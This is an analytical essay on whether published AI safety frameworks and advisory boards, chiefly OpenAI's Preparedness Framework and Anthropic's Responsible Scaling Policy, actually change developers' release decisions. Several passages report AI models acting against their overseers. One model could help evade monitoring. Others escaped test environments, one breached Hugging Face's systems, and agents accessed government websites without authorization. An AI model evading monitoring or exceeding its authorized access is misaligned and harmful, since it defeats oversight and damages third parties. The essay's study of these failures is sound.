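# Do Published AI Safety Frameworks and External Advisory Boards Constrain Developers' Decisions?

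## What safety frameworks and advisory boards are

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies wrote the first frameworks without being legally required to, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own voluntary. Legislators have since built on these frameworks in laws such as California's SB 53.

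Some of the bodies associated with these policies consist of the developer's own staff, others consist of outside experts or testing organisations, and a few are part of the company's board or rank above it. Most can only advise, but some can stop a release. Developers cite the policies and the bodies as evidence that something other than commercial pressure governs their decisions, but critics doubt this.

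### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the developer will have stated safeguards in place or will not proceed. The rest of the document covers how the developer tests for the threshold, who judges the results, what the developer tells the public and how it can change the policy.

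OpenAI tracks three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, given tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal.

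The requirements in OpenAI's framework depend on which threshold a model has crossed. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before the model goes to customers, along with tighter security and, for large-scale use inside the company, protection against the model itself acting harmfully. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and the company must halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection. In both cases, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework includes tables of possible safeguards, which OpenAI describes as illustrations and not as a checklist. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protection.

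Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, based its early Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on levels of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's history, the company defined these levels and matched each to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic could not put the next set in place in time, it was to pause development and deployment. The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer.

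ASL-3 shows what such a bundle looks like. In October 2024 Anthropic had not yet needed it and published a sketch of what it was building, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates. The main worry was users seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Against them the company planned four layers:

- access rules that would loosen the safeguards only for vetted partners
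- classifiers, which are models that read prompts and answers in real time and can step in
- slower monitoring, in which for example a cheap model scans traffic and refers anything suspicious to a stronger one
- a rapid procedure for patching new jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's refusals

A separate list covered measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. More than one person would have to authorise access to them, and planted fake weights would help expose intruders. Anthropic labelled all of this non-binding. The binding requirement was to meet the ASL-3 standards for security or deployment once a model crossed the relevant threshold.

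The two companies made much the same kind of promise, but OpenAI organized its by danger and Anthropic by level. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, dropping the unilateral promise to pause in version 3.0 in February 2026. The newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too, weeks after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

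### How the frameworks spread

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies from several continents agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which each would publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. The commitments are voluntary and specify no penalty, but they gave a practice of three companies the standing of an international norm and allowed outsiders to count who had complied. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from before OpenAI replaced its beta in April 2025, lists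 eleven companies with a published framework. They include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI (with a draft), South Korea's NAVER and Abu Dhabi's G42. Seven signatories had published no such framework, including NVIDIA, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had instead summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

Some companies now have two frameworks. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of California and EU law, and says it will keep using its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes beyond what the law requires.

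### One release decision, step by step

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. More of the process is public than usual.

**Testing.** The developer runs most of the tests. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff run automated evaluations on each covered model. Reaching a score set in advance suggests that the model may be near a threshold. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, staff test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. If the results are unclear, they add slower tests, such as expert attacks on the system or laboratory studies.

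In early August, these tests and the views of experts led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further testing, in which the model scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so staff built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed over the summer. While working on that set, the model found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine.

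In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also examined how well people can follow and monitor Astra's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the institute found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. But it had limited time, could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

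**Recommendation.** Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and describe the protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Under the framework, its recommendations should be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

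The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership may reject the SAG's advice or decide without the SAG, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

**Disclosure.** OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. The public gets a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards and which OpenAI may redact. Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold, that its safeguards were sufficient, and that only a small group of testers would at first get its advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI published the full card on release day with a shorter summary, *Safety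 overview* (2026). Six days later, it added a caution to the card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI's announcement of 1 September gives the company's conclusion and a fair amount of the evidence, but it names neither the SAG nor the board committee. Readers cannot tell what the SAG advised or whether leadership followed the advice. This matters for the question of constraint because a disagreement that leadership lost would be among the clearest signs that the procedure had worked.

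The procedure has since changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model passes to the next stage. The SAG's written role is now looser, since determinations "may be reviewed" with it. Anthropic publishes system cards and, since version 3.0, a periodic Risk Report covering all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

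### Four kinds of body around a developer

People use "safety board" for groups with very different powers. These groups fall into four kinds based on what they can do to a release, and OpenAI has had an example of each.

| Kind of body | Example | Who appoints it | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety group | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | Recommends; leadership may reject |
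| Advisory panel | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | Advises; the company may ignore it |
| External reviewer | Apollo Research | OpenAI, by agreement | Assesses and reports; no part in the decision |
| Oversight body | Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | Can delay a release |

The Expert Council, which OpenAI set up in October 2025, advises on how the company's products affect users' mental health and has no role under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's two frameworks create no standing panel of outsiders for severe risks, but the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can choose to seek independent expert opinions.

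ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of reviewers but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

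The Safety and Security Committee was formed in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2025), it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, which makes it the only body in the table with direct power over release decisions.

In the first three rows, the company picks the people who will judge it. A government tester such as the UK institute is an exception, although it also needs the developer to provide the model in time. Anthropic has tried another arrangement through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose trustees can elect directors. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

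### Two answers to the question

The people who run AI companies hold most firmly that frameworks and boards constrain developers' decisions. OpenAI says that its requirements slow its releases, and that it has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a critic in October 2026 with a list of sacrifices the company had made. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the list included delaying the Mythos model, filtering heavily for biological risks and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Not all of these follow from a safety framework, so the list is better evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices than that its written policy forces it to.

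The other answer is that the documents and panels mostly legitimise decisions, making them look acceptable to outsiders without changing them. Advocates, independent watchdogs and some public officials lean this way. Amodei's critic, Nathan Calvin, put RSP version 3.0 on his own list beside Anthropic's enormous purchases of computing power. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the watchdog ailabwatch judged the 2025 text clearly better than the one it replaced but "not much of a commitment" in substance, since it sets no level of assurance that the safeguards must reach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

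Many people hold a view somewhere in between. Thezvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly and sees no scheme behind them, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei himself pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. When a model is delayed, outsiders can't tell from the delay alone whether the policy caused it or the company had its own reasons to wait.

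## What it means to constrain a decision

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of an AI model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A willing developer would hold the model back even without a safety framework or a board. A framework or board therefore constrains a developer only to the extent that it adds to that willingness, so that the company acts differently, or later, than it would have if nobody had written the framework or set up the board.

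### Why compliance is not enough

Scholars of international treaties have argued over the same comparison. By the mid-1990s, one group had found that states mostly comply with treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that most treaties ask states to depart only slightly from what they would have done anyway. They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music education do any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and in a district that has made no cuts. She counts about as many mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier pieces.

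Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done otherwise. They suggest using conditions at signing, or the trend beforehand, as a rough baseline. The same baseline works for AI companies. If a developer already blocks requests for help with biological weapons and then promises to keep blocking them, it complies from the first day without changing what it does. The promise may constrain the developer later, if customers complain about the filter and the sales team wants to remove it.

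Companies also choose whether to make promises. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because of the legal commitment or because of the conditions that led them to sign. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), argues that a treaty can both screen for states already inclined to comply and constrain those that sign. That seems right for AI too. A company whose founders worry about catastrophe is more likely to publish a demanding framework and would probably be fairly careful without one, but the framework may still affect its decisions when money is tight.

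For the same reason, strong wording is poor evidence of constraint. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic at 49%, OpenAI at 35%, Microsoft at 25% and Amazon at 21%, but cautions that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance. It also suggests that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious documents because they face less pressure to act on them.

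A framework can also change how a company reaches a decision without changing the decision. OpenAI's staff write reports for the Safety Advisory Group before a release. If leadership would have released the same model on the same day with the same safeguards without those reports, the framework has not constrained the decision. The reports constrain the decision when they include a fact or an objection that changes the outcome. Legitimation changes how an audience views a decision without changing the decision itself. (Sociologists use the term "decoupling" when formal policy differs from actual practice.) One policy can both constrain and legitimate. For example, a framework that delays a release by a month may also give the eventual release more credit than it deserves.

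### Whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards

A policy can stop a release altogether, which is its most drastic effect and probably its rarest. It can also affect when a model comes out, who gets it and what safeguards come with it. If the Preparedness Framework caused OpenAI to restrict GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities at launch, it constrained the company even though the launch went ahead.

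News reports often treat several decisions as one, so it helps to specify which decision changed. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes them as a delay to the early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also reports a delay to training. A policy might explain one of these decisions but not the others.

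### Four tests

Nobody can rerun 2026 without the frameworks, so any claim of constraint has to rest on circumstantial evidence. That evidence is strongest when a case passes four tests:

1. The step was costly. The company gave up revenue, time or part of its lead.
2. The policy or the body called for the step before the company took it.
3. No other cause explains the step as well. The usual candidates are a law, an incident, publicity and commercial interest.
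4. The company could not cheaply have reinterpreted or changed the rule.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to pass all four. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reports its work to users. Withholding it probably hurt OpenAI, which began its annual developer conference the next day without the model. It is less clear that the Preparedness Framework called for the decision. The framework sets thresholds for three dangers, and overstepping instructions is not one of them, although some of the framework's safeguards address harmful acts by the model itself.

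OpenAI held back a model, but there is little evidence that its published framework was the reason. It had other reasons. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and a model that oversteps its instructions is a worse product. If the standard was OpenAI's own, the company could also have declared that the model met it.

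Anthropic's November delays are somewhat more plausible examples of constrained decisions. Amodei called the delays to release and internal use costly, and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. GovAI notes that Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy still commits the company to classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, so the pause in releases may stem from the policy. The training delay is harder to trace to a rule. According to Scripps News, Amodei described it as a proactive step and not a response to a security or safety risk, so a threshold probably didn't trigger it. Both delays followed a summer of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. They also came days after Anthropic's stock market debut. New shareholders make a delay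 more expensive, but a company in the public eye also gains more from looking careful.

A company can change a rule most easily when nobody outside it can object. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI labs revise their commitments unilaterally and that no forum exists in which they must justify their safety decisions. Reinterpreting a rule can be even easier, because the company usually judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold. GovAI relays Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare higher capability levels, since doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A stricter rule can therefore constrain a company less if it discourages the company from admitting an inconvenient test result.

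The tests will miss some real constraint. Anthropic says it intended its first policy partly as "an internal forcing function" to make its own staff prioritize important safeguards. A public goal can get busy teams to finish a safeguard months earlier, out of public view, without delaying any release or requiring the company to give up much. But outsiders have less reason to believe there was constraint in a case that fails the tests.

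### Why a company would keep a costly promise

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people in a bargain can bind themselves to do what they will later prefer not to do. Others will believe such a promise only if the person making it stands to lose by breaking it. People can stake their reputation in public, which works only if outsiders can see both the promise and the outcome, or they can make themselves open to lawsuits. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not hold it to repayment. Vague terms weaken a commitment because they leave room for excuses.

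Safety frameworks rely mostly on developers' concern for their reputations. GovAI argues that Anthropic's promise to pause made it riskier for the company's reputation to release a model without adequate protection, because doing so would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. But Anthropic's old policy also had a loophole, a published clause about competitors that made every commitment conditional.

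If a company looks only to its own interests, it will keep a promise when

G < S + p × (F + R + T)

Here G is what the company gains by breaking the promise, S is its loss when staff resign or lose motivation, and p is the chance that outsiders find out. If they do, the company loses F in fines, R in reputation with customers, and T in the trust that regulators and partners place in its next promise. S is outside the bracket because many staff will know about the breach whether or not outsiders find out.

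Here is an example with invented numbers. A company has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready, which will take eight more weeks. Waiting costs it $50 million a week, so breaking the promise would save it $400 million. If it breaks the promise, it expects to lose $100 million through staff departures and sees a 50% chance that outsiders will notice. If they notice, it will lose another $100 million in fines, $500 million in business and $300 million in future trust. The expected cost of breaking the promise is 100 + 0.5 × 900, or $550 million, which is more than the $400 million saved, so the company waits.

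Then it learns that a rival will release a comparable model in two weeks. Most customers who switch during the remaining six weeks will not come back, which adds $300 million to the cost of waiting.

| Invented figures, in $ million | No rival | Rival due in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing at once | 400 | 700 |
| Expected cost of breaking the promise | 550 | 550 |
| Decision | Wait | Release |

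The promise and the danger have not changed, but to make waiting worthwhile again, the fine would have to rise above $400 million, or the chance of discovery above two thirds. A competitor clause would make waiting even less worthwhile, because it would let the company release openly without breaking any rule. The company would then face no fine and less damage to its reputation, just when it had more to gain from releasing.

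The possible harm to the public is not part of this sum unless courts, customers or employees make the company bear some of it. Downs and colleagues similarly argue that a punishment has to match what the violator gains, which may be more or less than the harm to others. They also show why more ambitious promises need more enforcement. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100%, two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. By the same logic, concern for its reputation might be enough to make a company keep a promise to publish a test report, but not a promise to stop training for a year.

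Future trust is the vaguest term in the inequality, but companies do lose it. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, GovAI noted that some people had lost trust in the company's commitments, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a whole post about the company going back on its word. Anthropic presumably judged the loss bearable, since it made the change anyway.

In the invented example, the rival's release is fixed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that can each speed up or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They mainly study outcomes in which each firm responds to the current state of the race. Among these, only racing is stable if the risk is low,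 only restraint is stable if it is high, and either can persist in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can get further ahead before the other responds. So having a rival does not always make restraint irrational. But two companies that fear a disaster might also slow down without any policy, so that fear is another explanation to rule out before crediting a framework.

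Some experimental evidence suggests that a rival can push people towards unsafe choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where unsafe development moved a player 1.5 steps per round and safe development moved them one. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, a result that was consistent across the statistical models. The evidence for an effect of falling behind was weaker, reaching significance in only one of the two fullest models. The players were not executives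 with a published policy to defend, so the experiment is better evidence of competitive pressure than of how well a framework withstands it.

### Decisions that leave no trace

If a product team drops an idea because it knows the company's safety group would object, the policy has worked, but nobody outside the company will hear of it. A release that lacks a promised safeguard leaves a public model and a system card that critics can check against the policy. The public record therefore undercounts the releases that a policy prevented. GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare case in which outsiders learned of a model that a company had decided not to release.

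Other gaps in the record make the companies look better than they are. Companies can publicise delays that make them look responsible and keep quiet about breaches that only employees know of. Like the orchestras, they can also write rules they expect to be able to follow. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, so counting breaches or delays doesn't measure constraint.

Comparisons give better evidence of whether a policy constrained a decision. Internal documents could show a release plan, then an objection based on the policy, then a changed plan. Researchers can also compare companies that face the same pressure under different rules, or one company before and after it changes a rule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it still delayed models in November. The delays suggest that Anthropic's caution did not depend on the promise alone. They do not establish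 how much the promise had mattered, because there were only a few and they followed a summer of hacking incidents.

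## How much discretion the frameworks leave

How easily a company can reinterpret its rules depends a good deal on how it wrote them. A rule that forbade release until an outside laboratory had confirmed a particular result would leave little room for interpretation, but the frameworks contain few such rules. After a model is tested and before it is released, the developer's own employees decide whether it has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, whether a rival's conduct changes the answer, and whether to take the safety group's advice.

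### Has the model crossed the threshold?

Most thresholds describe in words what a model could help someone do. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two experts could watch the same trial and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. OpenAI runs automated tests but decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and its Frontier Governance Framework uses nearly the same wording.

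OpenAI also chooses the tests. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's capabilities only if it thinks a release warrants a deeper look and such testing is "available and feasible".

A few thresholds include numbers. Under one of OpenAI's two definitions, self-improvement is Critical if AI produces a generational advance, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, which a model can reach if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. For example, if developers' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each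 triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times a year, and at a doubled pace it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The arithmetic is exact, but Anthropic's staff have to use judgement to estimate the normal pace, the current pace and the share of the difference that is due to automation. Another drawback of OpenAI's version is that nobody can confirm several months of acceleration until it is well under way, which the company acknowledges by calling the measure a "lagging indicator".

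In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 regardless of its decision on the threshold. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic kept that promise far more easily than they could check its judgment about the threshold.

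Judgement can also lead to more caution. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. Astra's Critical rating started as a precaution of this kind.

### Are the safeguards good enough?

To decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, OpenAI's staff list the ways a model could cause the harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure the safeguards' effectiveness and how effective they must be. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then judges the result as a whole, with no numerical limit on the risk that may remain.

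The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to giving a figure. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. But the company gives no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether it would accept a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an incident.

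OpenAI's framework was least specific about the most dangerous models. OpenAI must halt work on a Critical model until a Critical standard of protection exists, but OpenAI itself writes that standard. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, eleven days after the company had determined that Astra might be Critical, and it still described the revision as future work. By then OpenAI had considerably tightened its monitoring and security, which gave Astra some protection, but outsiders had no published Critical standard to compare those measures with.

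A rating also doesn't determine who gets access to a model. With Astra, OpenAI restricted only the advanced cyber abilities. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, in November only to vetted security customers. The difference makes sense because OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit flaws, but OpenAI decided access case by case.

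Sometimes a framework's wording is unclear. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The risk description beside that requirement mentions cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. This could mean that the safeguards are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy, or the mention of autonomy could just be part of the explanation of the risk. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose from these two readings.

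Anthropic once prescribed bundles of protections. In version 3.4, Anthropic instead recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument", for each threshold, that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like. It thinks the best answer is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but until such third parties exist, each developer judges its own arguments.

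Anthropic's most checkable promise is that its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons will stay at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it introduced with its ASL-3 protections. Testers could check this by running the same attacks against the old and new systems. Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics and gives no guarantee against attackers who adapt, but a comparison with an existing system leaves much less room for interpretation than words like "strong" or "sufficient".

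### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's competitor clause is in its 2025 framework, the latest published version when the company announced its rewrite. Anthropic's was in version 2 of its policy and last appeared in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Passed a capability threshold, or come close to passing it, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world |
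| Proof needed | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it | None specified |
| Effect on risk | OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk | Anthropic reasons that its own addition to the risk would be small |
| Lower limit | Safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and OpenAI must share evidence of this | None specified |
| Public duty | Acknowledge the change | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest in making the case to the US government for regulation |

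OpenAI's clause is harder to use than Anthropic's. Anthropic could have acted before a rival had crossed a risk threshold, and could have lowered its own safeguards as far as it liked. But only Anthropic would have had to publicly acknowledge the overall danger and push for regulation.

OpenAI's lower limit prevents a race to the very bottom, but it still allows safeguards to weaken considerably. Suppose one developer protects its models very well, a second fairly well and a third hardly at all. If the first two both had OpenAI's clause and could meet its other conditions, each could reduce its safeguards to just above the third's level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

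The argument for such clauses is strongest for misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from an unprotected model gains little from a second one, so a second developer that keeps strict filters loses customers and prevents little harm. The argument is weaker if the second model is more capable or has many more users. It is weaker still for models that act against their developers' wishes, because each poorly controlled model is a separate source of danger, and a rival's does not make the developer's own any safer.

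OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the SAG assesses safeguards in the ordinary way, it weighs, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not have to announce this as an adjustment, so it could lower its standard without the public notice that the clause requires. OpenAI's published explanations for Astra show no sign that this happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

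Version 2 of Anthropic's policy set a high standard and allowed an exception if a rival fell short. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, and now has plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do, along with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to keeping in line with the recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research. That may be right, but uncertainty about what rivals are doing now leaves Anthropic free to do less than it recommends, whereas under the old policy it left the strict rule in force.

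### Who can reject the safety group's advice

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the SAG. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, and decides which members to reappoint when their one-year terms end. Giving the SAG a veto would therefore change less than it might seem to, because members who blocked a release that executives wanted would need those executives to reappoint them within a year.

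The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework itself and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. If the group objected that a release would break a rule, leadership could overrule the objection or change the rule. The board could reverse either decision, so its independence matters more than anything in the SAG's terms.

Even so, a group that can only recommend may make a bad decision riskier for executives. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. An executive who overruled a written warning would know that colleagues could learn of it and that a court might read it. OpenAI promises the public only its own reasoning for a release. It could also have promised to disclose when leadership rejected the group's advice, which would have revealed little confidential information.

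OpenAI is clear about who decides. In most frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, readers can't tell who has the final decision or a veto. Of the twelve developers studied, only Anthropic described in detail a dedicated executive role in charge of risk, and eight did not mention even a related role. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

### What scores of the texts measure

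The same study, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025, is the most detailed attempt to measure this. Its researchers drew 65 weighted criteria from risk-management practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored twelve frameworks on each criterion and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's 49% score covers only some of the criteria. The researchers also combined the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion, which gave a composite score of 54%.

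| Part of the framework | Composite of best practices | Median developer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Most scored close to zero on promising to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps such as pausing development.

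These scores measure how much a document promises, compared with what the researchers think a mature risk policy should promise. A developer could quickly raise its score by adding paragraphs, without changing its practices. The researchers acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice and that their scoring is subjective, and they suggest that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The scores are better evidence about accountability than about developers' practices, because outsiders can't use a text that leaves a decision open to show that the developer decided wrongly.

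### What scores of conduct measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what companies had done to fulfil eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI companies, starting in July 2023. The commitments cover testing models by attacking them, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made content, publishing models' abilities and limits, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. The companies are a broader group than those that have published safety frameworks, and include Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce.

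The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording, and answered each for 16 companies. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had about five months to make any evidence public.

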